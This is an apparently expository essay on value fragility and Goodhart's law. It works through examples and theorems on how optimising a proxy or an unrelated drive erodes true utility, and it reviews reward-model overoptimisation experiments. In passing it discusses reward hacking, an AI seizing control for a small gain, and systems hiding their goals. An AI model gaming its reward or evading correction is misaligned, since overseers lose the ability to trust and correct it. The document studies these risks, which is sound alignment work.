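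A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* replies that the paperclip maximiser stops exploring only because nothing is left to find in this example. An efficient agent in a mostly unexplored space avoids repeating itself, so the commenter regards boredom as an instrumental value that all such agents would share. Another critic of Yudkowsky points out that parrots and dogs suffer from boredom, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't. The animals that get bored tend to live longer, have fewer young and face more varied conditions, so they depend more on learning. If powerful minds have to keep competing in a changing world, the critic expects them to keep learning and so keep getting bored.

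How much the first reply helps depends on how long the exploring lasts. Judging by video games, it can end abruptly. *Elden Ring* is designed to challenge even an expert for hours, but players have found a way to finish it in under seven minutes, mostly by running through doors and twitching on the spot. Anyone who only wants to finish quickly has little reason to play it any other way. The universe may have more to discover than a video game does.

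Competition could keep agents learning for longer, but they would learn whatever helped them win, and they could do this without enjoying novelty or producing anything we would find interesting. Someone would also have to keep the competition going. Even if both replies succeed, they show only that boredom would survive. An agent can explore very well without caring whether its friendships are real or whether anyone is conscious.

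Other commenters doubt that the boredom Yudkowsky describes is a general human value. One contrasts people who must have the newest *Final Fantasy* with people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still have fun. Another replies that the *Mario Kart* players may be noticing small novelties that everyone else misses. If the first commenter is right, leaving out boredom would be a disaster only by some people's values.

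### Leaving something out and putting something in

Yudkowsky's three minds each lack something that humans value, whereas an agent with an unrelated drive has something extra. If it maximises U + λD, where U includes all the values of the people concerned, it still has a reason to provide variety, real friendships and conscious experience.

Adding a drive can still have the same result as removing a value. Suppose the school cook cares about quality and variety, and the worth of her menu is again the product of the hours she spends on each. She also loves polishing copper pans, and each hour of polishing counts for λ in her decisions. If she polishes for p of her 10 hours and divides the rest equally between quality and variety, the menu is worth (10 − p)²/4.

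With λ at 2.4, she never touches a pan, because a week of polishing is worth 24 and the best menu is worth 25. With λ at 2.6, a week of polishing is worth 26, so she polishes for all ten hours and the menu is worth nothing. The pupils are then as badly off as they were with the cook who had no interest in variety, although this cook cares about variety as much as they do. She never divides her week between the two tasks, because each hour she takes from the menu makes the remaining hours she spends on it less valuable.

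So adding a drive has the same effect as removing a component of value when the drive takes so much time or material that none is left for a component the rest of the value depends on. This can't happen if the drive is easily satisfied. For example, if the cook loses interest in her pans after one hour, the menu will be worth at least 20.25 however large λ is.

A drive can also cancel a value directly. Removing a component C from U gives U − C, which is the same as adding a drive D = −C with a weight of 1. A mind with ordinary boredom and an equally strong love of repetition would behave as if it had neither. But such a drive is related to U, and if C varies independently of the rest of U, the drive is negatively correlated with U.

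Yudkowsky's examples therefore give us no direct reason to fear a weak, unrelated drive. To apply them, we would also have to show that the drive becomes strong enough to displace something essential.

### Two agents with slightly different values

Carlsmith has restated value fragility as a claim about any two agents whose considered values differ slightly. He says that if someone optimises the future very intensely for one agent's values, we should by default expect that future to be worth little by the other's. This version covers added values as well as missing ones, so it applies to a designer who wants U and a machine that maximises U + λD.

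The fragility claim can't be true of every pair of utility functions that we might call slightly different. Because of the 2ε limit, two utility functions that nearly agree about every state are not fragile with respect to each other. The claim must be about values that are similar in some other way, such as having similar descriptions or agreeing about familiar cases.

The main argument for fragility is still that a correlation over a small set of options may break down over a larger one. Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to people as well as machines. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about a great deal in ordinary life, but given unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian would be content to leave it empty. If any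 difference in values is enough to make such power dangerous, you should be afraid of giving it to your friends, and even to yourself after a book has slightly changed your mind. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, and that anyone who relies on the argument has to explain why it doesn't lead to that conclusion.

Carlsmith also separates value fragility from the question of whether people's values would still differ after reflection. Two people who disagree now might come to share the same considered values, and fragility would then give neither any reason to fear the other. Or they might still disagree slightly but be happy with each other's ideal futures. You would have reason to expect your neighbour's ideal future to be nearly worthless only if reflection preserves small differences and those differences are disastrous.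 Carlsmith guesses that many small variations on one person would reach the same values, and he wouldn't be surprised if other people's ideal futures were pretty great by his own standards. But elsewhere he warns that convergence among humans is a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

The two-agent version also raises the question of how much a machine would value a future run by humans. Carlsmith argues that a machine that could take over the world very easily might do so for a 1% improvement, whether or not value is fragile. If a takeover would be difficult and risky, the size of the improvement matters more, and a machine that regarded the human future as worthless would have much more to gain.

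A future optimised for U would not be worthless by the standards of a machine that maximises U + λD, if λD has a small range. That future contains at least as much U as the one that maximises U + λD, so it can only fall short in D.

### When is value not fragile?

Carlsmith's simplest exception involves one agent that wants at least one paperclip and another that wants as many as possible. The second agent's ideal future fully satisfies the first, but the first agent's ideal future may contain only one paperclip, so fragility can hold in one direction and not the other. In general, an agent that is easy to satisfy has less to fear from other agents' goals.

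Values that concern avoiding something are often easy to satisfy. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would accept a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks, because none of these suffer. For such a person, the average state of the universe may be nearly as good as the best one. Only agents whose goals led them to create suffering would threaten what she values.

Fragility also fails if one agent gives enough weight to how things go by the other's values. Carlsmith says a little goodwill may not be enough. He might wish every ant well and still never do anything for ants, because he has too many other priorities. Goodwill may also fall short because the other agent wants far more than a small share of the world, or because the agent with goodwill misunderstands what the other wants.

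A machine that maximises U + λD gives U full weight, so it has more than a little goodwill towards its designers. If it spends half the universe's resources on U, and U rises in proportion to resources, the designers lose half of what they could have had. That is an enormous loss, but much smaller than the nearly total loss the fragility claim predicts.

Another open question is how intense the optimisation has to be. Paperclips and human values have so little in common that even a mild effort to promote one will produce very little of the other. Carlsmith suspects that this example unfairly favours the claim that value is fragile. He asks us to consider instead an AI system that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong concepts of all three. For example, it might think that rounding a number is a lie, and so tell a traveller that her train leaves at 8:03 and twenty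 seconds. Carlsmith thinks that when values are this similar, it takes fairly extreme optimisation before the system's behaviour becomes radically different from what we wanted, but he doesn't know how much.

Many people also feel that the danger is smaller if several agents share power, even if none of those agents has exactly the same values as them. Carlsmith is sympathetic but can't find a strong argument for this. If one machine would fill the universe with paperclips, several might fill it with paperclips, staples and drawing pins. The machines might also make binding agreements and act as one agent with a combined goal. Rivals might keep one another from pursuing their goals to extremes, or having to live together might lead to something good, but he has trouble saying why the result would be good for someone whose values none of them shared.

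One commenter offers the example of a completely selfish man. The rest of the world is billions of times more powerful than he is and doesn't share his values. Other people could easily take all his possessions, but they leave him alone because of laws, moral norms and respect for others. A weak agent can therefore do well among stronger ones with different goals. But the man's safety depends on the others accepting these rules, and a large number of agents without them might take his possessions. Carlsmith reaches a similar view about AI systems: whatever is good needs enough power behind it to survive, so avoiding a dictator isn't enough.

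### Are small differences catastrophic?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, looks for gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would be an existential risk, and several of her objections concern value fragility. She points out that leaving out boredom sets a whole component of value to zero, which tells us little about smaller errors. One could also call human faces fragile in this sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, but machine-learning systems trained on many photographs almost never do. Forgetting boredom is likewise a mistake someone would make when writing down human values from memory, and Grace thinks that people formed their views about fragility when writing values down seemed closer to the plan.

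This objection undermines the inference from Yudkowsky's examples to a general claim about slightly wrong values. Carlsmith accepts that the examples are quite specific but notes that Yudkowsky has sometimes made the general claim too. Yudkowsky imagines an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and says that if we begin to mutate it, the value of what an AI creates from it falls off rapidly.

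That may be true of mutated descriptions but not of learned values. One wrong character in a recipe can change 10 grams of salt to 90 and produce a very different soup. A cook who has learned by tasting hundreds of soups is more likely to be wrong by a gram or two. Yudkowsky's claim is about errors like the one in the recipe, whereas Grace expects errors in learned values to be like the cook's.

The analogy with faces also has a weakness. A face generator is built to produce typical faces, whereas an optimiser looks for the state with the highest score. Of all possible images, the one that a system rated most face-like might be very odd, even if the system rated ordinary photographs correctly. The success of face generators is good evidence that machines can learn what people value in familiar cases, but weaker evidence that we would like the world a machine rated highest.

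Grace also argues that human values form a region rather than a single point. People probably differ somewhat even after reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI system's values fall within this region, a future it controls should be no worse in expectation than one controlled by some other human. Here Grace is disputing what an AI-controlled future should be compared with. Someone who thinks other people's ideal futures are nearly worthless can accept this argument and still expect a disaster. Grace replies that this person should then worry about a more general problem than AI.

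How well a system learns determines whether its values would fall within that region. Grace expects the error to shrink with more data, unless training accidentally produces a system that has other goals and hides them. She says she knows of no slight difference in utility functions that would be catastrophic, and asks whether we are supposed to fear an AI that values satisfaction a little too much relative to joy.

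Average and total utilitarianism, which Carlsmith mentions as fairly similar views, are a possible example. The first ranks outcomes by average welfare and the second by total welfare. They rank all outcomes identically if the population is fixed, so no amount of training data about a fixed population could show which one a system had learned. But suppose the system can choose between ten billion people with a welfare of 10 each and ten people with a welfare of 11 each. Average utilitarianism favours the ten people, while total utilitarianism favours the ten billion, because their total welfare is 100 billion rather than 110.

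Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's general reason to expect errors like this. An agent with a false belief will make wrong predictions, and seeing them fail will correct the belief. But nothing corrects a utility function that gives the right answers in training and the wrong ones elsewhere. Carlsmith replies that this is also true of humans. Grace could say the same about average and total utilitarianism, since human philosophers defend both.

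In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work answers Grace's objections or that a slightly different version of the risk argument avoids them. They also argue that current methods for aligning AI systems with human goals are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. If they are right about the methods, a system's values may be far from ours, and Grace's claim that small differences are tolerable would not help us even if it were true.

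Grace also objects to the assumption that advanced systems will optimise intensely. She imagines a machine built from a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules, which reliably tidies a house but never looks for new ways to make it tidier. Its rules might reflect slightly wrong ideas about tidiness, so the owner might find her books in the wrong order, but the machine would not seize resources such as a power station to clean better. Value could therefore be fragile without making a machine of this kind harmful.

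Grace's point about learning is less reassuring for a drive that a designer adds deliberately. More data may reduce the difference between what a system learns and what its training rewards. But if the training rewards U + λD, a perfect learner will also acquire D, with its full weight λ.

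## Does stronger optimisation make an unrelated drive more harmful?

A hotel manager is hiring a pianist for the bar. He wants someone who plays well, but he also prefers tall people, and he hires whoever scores highest on the two combined. Among the applicants, height is unrelated to playing ability. If only one person applies, his preference for height makes no difference because he has nobody else to choose. If a thousand people apply, he can be very selective, but he will select partly for height.

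If an employer hiring a pianist has a weakness for tall people, more applicants will still get him a better pianist, though not as good a one as he would have found by ignoring height. If his weakness were for rich people, he would end up with a pianist of roughly average ability once there were enough applicants, because the richest people are further above the average in wealth than the tallest people are in height.

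### Choosing the best of n

Let U be how well an applicant plays and D the applicant's height, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Suppose U and D are independent and normally distributed. The manager meets n applicants and hires the one with the highest U + λD.

The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution has an expected value, m(n), of 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and about 3.24 for a thousand. It grows slowly, roughly as the square root of 2 ln n, and reaches only 4.86 for a million draws.

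The score U + λD is also normal, with variance 1 + λ². The winning score is therefore m(n)√(1 + λ²) on average. To find how much of this is playing, we need the expected U of an applicant with a given score s. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for a normal quantity with independent normal noise added: selection divides its effort between the two in proportion to their variances. Here U has variance 1 and λD has variance λ², so the expected U is s/(1 + λ²). Putting in the winning score gives

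expected U = m(n)√(1 + λ²)/(1 + λ²) = m(n)/√(1 + λ²).

With a thousand applicants, a manager who ignores height gets a pianist 3.24 standard deviations above average. At λ = 1 he gets 2.29, and at λ = 3 he gets 1.02. If he hires on height alone, he gets 0, the same as if he had chosen at random.

For any fixed λ, expected U keeps rising as n grows, so the manager never has a reason to turn applicants away. With λ = 1, expected U is 1.09 for ten applicants, 2.29 for a thousand and 3.44 for a million. A manager who ignores height would do better by 0.45, 0.95 and 1.42 respectively. The drive therefore does more harm as the search gets wider, although the loss is always about 29% of the expected U he would get by ignoring height.

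The drive wastes most of the manager's searching. At λ = 1, a manager who meets a thousand people does about as well as one who meets 55 and ignores height. At λ = 3, that number falls to about four.

### A drive with extreme values

Now suppose the manager doesn't care about height but likes applicants to be rich. Wealth is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous rather than because both are fairly large.

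Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what this does to selection. They model optimisation with a cutoff instead of a fixed number of draws: the agent takes a random option from among those whose score is at least t, and a higher t means stronger optimisation. Written for a score of U + D, their theorem has these conditions:

- U and D are independent, and U has a finite mean.
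- D is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that for large x, the sum of two independent draws of D is twice as likely to exceed x as a single draw is.
- The tail of U is sufficiently lighter than that of D. For some p greater than 1, t^p times the probability that U exceeds t, divided by the probability that D exceeds t, goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the expected U of the chosen option approaches the plain average of U as t goes to infinity, which is what the agent would expect without optimising. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

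If U and D are both standard normal, an option with a total score of 10 most likely has about 5 of each, since a single value of 10 is much rarer than two values of 5. A high score is then good evidence of a high U. Suppose instead that D exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. D then exceeds 10 about one time in a hundred, while U and D both exceeding 5 is hundreds of thousands of times less likely, because U almost never exceeds 5. So nearly every option with a score of 10 has an ordinary U and a large D.

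An ordinary U could still be a slightly better one than average, since a higher U leaves less for D to make up. The proof shows that this advantage also disappears. When t is very large, D's tail is so flat that an option with a U of 1 is hardly more likely to pass the cutoff than an option with a U of −1. Here is what happens with a normal U, this D and a weight of 1:

| Cutoff t | Share of options that pass | Expected U | Expected U if the agent selected the same share on U alone |
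|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 0.84 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.21 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.02 | 3.96 |

Expected U is highest at a cutoff near 3, where about one option in six passes. A higher cutoff makes the agent more selective but lowers expected U, which is why some designers propose quantilizers, agents that choose at random from a top fraction of their options.

Giving D a smaller weight delays the fall in expected U but doesn't prevent it. If U is normal and D is subexponential, λD satisfies the conditions for every positive λ, so expected U always eventually falls back to its average. The earlier limit on the loss, λ times the range of D, doesn't help here because D has no upper bound.

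For light tails, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that expected U rises without limit as the cutoff rises, provided that D is independent of U, D's tail falls faster than any exponential, and U has no upper bound. An exactly exponential tail gives an intermediate result. If D exceeds x with probability e^(−x) and U is standard normal, expected U rises towards 1. A longer queue of applicants would then help the manager, but the benefit would soon level off.

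### What if the drive is uncorrelated but not independent?

Both results require the drive to be independent of U. If it is only uncorrelated with U, like the cook's drive for salt, a wider search can do harm. Suppose half the applicants play well (U = 1) and are of average height (D = 0). The other half play badly (U = −1), and half of these are very tall (D = 3) and half very short (D = −3). Height is uncorrelated with playing ability, and no value of D is extreme. But with λ = 1, a tall bad pianist scores 2 and a good one scores 1. If ten people apply, the chance that at least one is tall and plays badly is 94%. A manager who hires the highest scorer of the ten can expect a U of about −0.89, while one who hires the first applicant can expect 0.

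Kwa and colleagues have a similar example. U is standard normal. D is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when U lies between −1 and 1, and is exactly 0 otherwise. D is then uncorrelated with U and light-tailed, but the highest scores come almost entirely from options with U between −1 and 1, because D can raise the score only in that range. They give the limit of expected U as 0, but it should be 1, because options with U near 1 can pass a high cutoff with the smallest D. With either limit, expected U stops rising, whereas it would rise without bound if D were independent of U and had the same light tail.

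A drive correlated with U can do more damage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and works out two cases. In the first, U and the error are both normal, with any correlation between them. If U varies more than the error, stronger selection still raises expected U without limit. If the error varies more, a negative correlation can make stronger selection lower expected U. With λ = 3 and a correlation of −0.5 between height and playing, the highest-scoring of a thousand applicants has an expected U of about −0.61, compared with 1.02 when the two are independent.

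In the second case, U has an exponential distribution, so its lowest value is 0, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when U is small. As selection gets stronger, expected U falls to 0. This is worse than catastrophic Goodhart, in which expected U only returns to the average of U. Surprisingly, expected U falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, because a huge error is then even stronger evidence that U is tiny.

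So independence gives an agent some protection even when the tail is heavy. An agent with an independent drive may gain nothing from searching, but its expected outcome is no worse than if it had chosen at random. A random choice may still be dreadful if, as with the piano, nearly all possible arrangements are bad.

### Does staying close to the starting point help?

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The reward model is a proxy for people's preferences, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

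They measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives an answer x with probability Q(x) and the trained model gives it with probability P(x), the KL divergence is the sum over all answers of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is measured in nats and is 0 if the models are identical. The training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

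The penalty works well if the quantity is normally distributed under the starting model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that a model with a divergence of K nats from the starting model can raise a normal reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. Taking the best of a thousand answers gives a divergence of about 5.9 nats, so the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, and selecting on U alone achieves 3.24. The same limit applies to a normal D, so a model that stays close to its starting point can't get very much of either U or D.

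Heavy tails remove this limit. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some other model has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. Suppose again that D exceeds x with probability 1/x². The starting model then gives an answer with D above a million once in a trillion times. If a trained model gives such an answer once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves as before, its average D rises by about 20, but its divergence is only about 0.00015 nats.

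The trick fails when D is normally distributed because a value of a million would be extremely rare. The divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more often the model gives such answers after training than before. This logarithm grows as the square of D if D is normal, which is faster than the reward grows, but it grows more slowly than the reward if D is heavy-tailed.

This result does not assume that U and D are independent. But it shows only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues do not think ordinary training would necessarily find them. If the reward has no upper limit, they think it more likely that training would increase both the reward and the divergence, which could allow U to grow. They are more worried about training that keeps the divergence fixed. Once the reward is huge, a model can get more reward at the same divergence by making its rare bad answers more extreme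 and letting its other answers get worse.

They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. If the chat model gave the best sequence they found 1% of the time, its divergence would be over 13 nats and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Picking the chat model's better answers would raise the reward far more per nat of divergence.

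This is decent evidence that these reward models had light tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. A light-tailed reward also suggests, but doesn't prove, that its error is light-tailed. Other rewards may behave differently. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, whose profits are known to be heavy-tailed. A designer could cap the agent's reward, but then the agent would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

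### Which kind of Goodhart's law is this?

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. They model the proxy as the goal plus normally distributed noise. The manager's score has the same form, with λD as the noise. They regard this kind as the most fundamental because any inexact measure has it.

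In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to states where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was designed to measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the system's behaviour can change sharply with little warning. A manager who understands regression can at least predict that his tall pianist will be worse than the score suggests. If he has only ever met people under two metres, he has no such formula for someone much taller.

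Causal Goodhart happens when someone intervenes on a proxy that doesn't cause the goal, as when a teacher raises pupils' marks by changing them in the register. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents exploit the proxy for their own goals. An unrelated drive can easily invite such exploitation. Once people learn that the manager likes tall people, bad pianists have a reason to wear thick-soled shoes, and apparent height is no longer independent of playing ability. Similarly, a thief who knew that a guard robot was curious could distract it with something interesting.

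The heavy-tailed case belongs with regressional Goodhart because it does not need a change in the relationship between U and D, although Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of regressional Goodhart has normal noise. Knowing the mechanism is therefore not enough to predict how bad the result will be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify cases by their results. They call Goodhart's law weak if overoptimising the measure is useless for the goal and strong if it is harmful, and prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

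Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign version. In the normal case, the correlation between score and goal among the selected options goes to zero as the cutoff rises, even though the goal keeps improving. When applicants all have almost the same very high score, the manager can't use it to tell which one plays best, but they are all much better than average. Someone who saw only the correlation vanish might wrongly conclude that they should stop selecting.

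### What happened in experiments with reward models?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how optimising a learned proxy affects the true reward. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons between answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either by picking the answer the proxy scored highest out of n or by reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold reward.

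The gold reward first rose and then fell as optimisation increased. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, with α and β depending on the proxy. The best-of-n formula, which peaks at d = α/(2β), was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and also held when tested up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy models and more data both gave higher peaks, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

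"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets α as reflecting regressional Goodhart and β as mostly reflecting extremal Goodhart. An independent, normally distributed drive would lower α and leave β at zero, so the gold reward would rise more slowly but never fall. The fall must therefore have another cause. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

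Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view from their own measurements. Light tails and independence together would rule out the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, so they suspect that the errors were not independent of the true reward, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails. The experiments are therefore better evidence about errors that a proxy picks up in learning than about a drive that is independent of everything the designer wants.

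In these experiments, the KL penalty made the gold reward stop changing sooner, much as ending training early would have, but did not raise it at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons of responses, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality.

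Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons helps, but less each time. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd ln k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing gains. It adds that reward models that reason more before judging are not necessarily more robust.

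Aouad and colleagues made the most detailed recent measurement, in September 2026. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For each proxy, they found the n that gave the highest gold reward.

This peak rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 57.1% for a formula in which the peak rises in proportion to M. The pattern held when noise reversed about a third of the labels. The formula also implies that the peak rises very slowly, since increasing M five-hundredfold, from 600 to 300,000, only raises √(ln M) from 2.5 to 3.6.

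Their explanation resembles the story of the hotel manager. They model the answers as independent normal draws and the comparisons as limited information about which draws are best. In this model, a developer should let the KL divergence grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, because going further risks optimising the proxy's mistakes. They have tested this only by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed model, and they suggest trying human preferences and actual policy training next.

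Both experiments treat the gold model's score as the truth. Gao and colleagues point out that real labels can also differ from what people want, for instance when a labeller prefers an answer that merely appears to do what was asked. If labellers have an unrelated drive, such as a taste for flattery, a gold model trained on their choices will reward it. The gold reward could then keep rising while the answers got worse.

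These experiments also leave open whether a more capable agent does more harm with the same flawed reward. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. They suggest that the larger model applied no more optimisation pressure. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this comparison covers only two sizes, and cites other work in which more capable agents given a misspecified reward often got more of the proxy reward and less of the true reward than weaker agents did.

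## What has been proved about optimising slightly wrong values?

The results about the hotel manager depend on how common extreme values of U and D are. Other theorems assume a particular difference between a proxy and U, such as the proxy leaving out something people value, and show how bad the outcome can be.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) describe each state of the world by a list of attributes, the amounts of things that people value. Raising any attribute increases people's utility U but also uses more resources, which are limited. Once the world reaches that limit, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.

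In the model, people can change the world only through a robot. They can't write down everything they value, so they give the robot a proxy that rises with some of those things and ignores the rest. The robot then moves the world through possible states, by any route, until the proxy is as high as it can be.

Their example is a website that recommends posts. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the posts and the well-being of the community. U is their sum. Because users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below 0, the best state has 5 of each and a U of 20.

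Suppose the site starts with 1 for revenue, 5 for engagement, 5 for diversity and 7 for well-being, so U is 18. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement. The system may pass through the best state on its way, but it won't stop there, because the proxy is only 10 in that state and can reach 14.1. It ends with 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, so U ends at 14.1, lower than when it started.

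Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level there. If the site still had a little diversity, the system could remove some of it and use the freed space to raise revenue. That would increase its proxy score, so the state would not be final.

Maximising a proxy that includes any three of the four attributes still leaves the site worse off, with U falling from 18 to 17.3. But if the site had started with only 3 of each attribute, and so a U of 12, any of these proxies would have improved it. The first theorem therefore doesn't show that an incomplete proxy makes things worse.

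### How far can true utility fall?

Suppose a travel-booking program is told to make a family's holiday as good as possible, and its proxy leaves out their bank balance. By the first theorem, it will spend until the balance reaches its lowest possible level, the overdraft limit. The family will come home with no savings if they can't borrow, or a million pounds in debt if the bank will lend them that much.

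Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition for this kind of unlimited loss. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it, ignoring the attributes' lowest levels, must be compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push U down to any level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

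Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the condition to hold. It holds if utility and cost are each a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, the cost of a further unit never approaches zero, and the utility gained per unit of cost falls towards zero as any one attribute increases.

Neth argues that the condition is too weak, because meeting it doesn't guarantee that U falls. His example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative, with 2^x + 2^y at most 20. The condition holds, and an agent that maximises happiness alone ends with a U of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each attribute, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. He also argues that the condition is too strong, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, and optimising a proxy can do harm in such a world too.

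He proposes a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The website meets this condition because its U starts at 18 and can't exceed 17.3 without diversity. Optimising any proxy that leaves out diversity must therefore eventually make the site worse than it was at the start. Actual Balance only requires a ranking of states, so it makes sense even to someone who doubts that value comes in exact amounts. But like both theorems, it concerns the long run, and it doesn't specify how soon the decline would begin.

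### Where does an unrelated drive fit?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people value everything in the proxy. Neth points out that the first theorem doesn't need this assumption, since its proof never uses U. The proxy could consist entirely of things people don't care about, as long as they compete with things people do care about.

Suppose the website's system has a drive for posts about canals. Nobody cares whether a post is about canals, but these posts take up space, so they count as a fifth attribute under the same constraint. If this is the system's only drive, it will reduce the other four attributes to 0, which minimises U.

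This is worse than the earlier result for an independent drive, where an agent that ignored U could still expect an average state. Here the state with the most canals also has the least of everything else. The shared constraint makes the drive and U conflict once the agent reaches the limit, as in the example of the gardener's pond in the dry summer.

The first theorem does not apply to a system that maximises U + λD, because that sum includes everything people value. In this example, the system divides its effort so that U ends at 40/√(4 + λ²):

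| Weight λ of the drive for canals | U reached | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 19.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 17.9 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 16.1 |

The drive has to count for twice as much as each valued attribute before it causes as much loss as leaving two of them out. For small weights the loss is about 2.5λ², so halving the weight cuts the loss to a quarter. The loss grows slowly at first because, under this constraint, the first few canals take very little space. The cook with the copper pans had no such constraint and switched suddenly from one extreme to the other.

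### Can the designers prevent the loss?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute as it was, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in U. For example, if the website's system must leave diversity at 5 and well-being at 7, it can raise revenue and engagement to 3.6 each, which raises U from 18 to 19.2. But the robot then has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

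The other remedy is for people to check the robot at regular intervals and either change its proxy or switch it off. Checks alone aren't enough, because a robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. To be safe against every possible robot, people would have to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only as far as it must to raise the others. If people give this robot a proxy made up of the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those that add the most utility for a given increase in cost, then a higher proxy guarantees a higher U near the current state. People have to update the proxy as the state changes, so the robot mustn't move too fast for them or interfere with the updates.

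Neither remedy guarantees the best state on its own, but combining them does if utility has diminishing returns and costs don't. At each step, people name the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. In the website example, revenue, at 1, is the most sensitive and well-being, at 7, is the least. One step brings both to 5 and raises U to 20.

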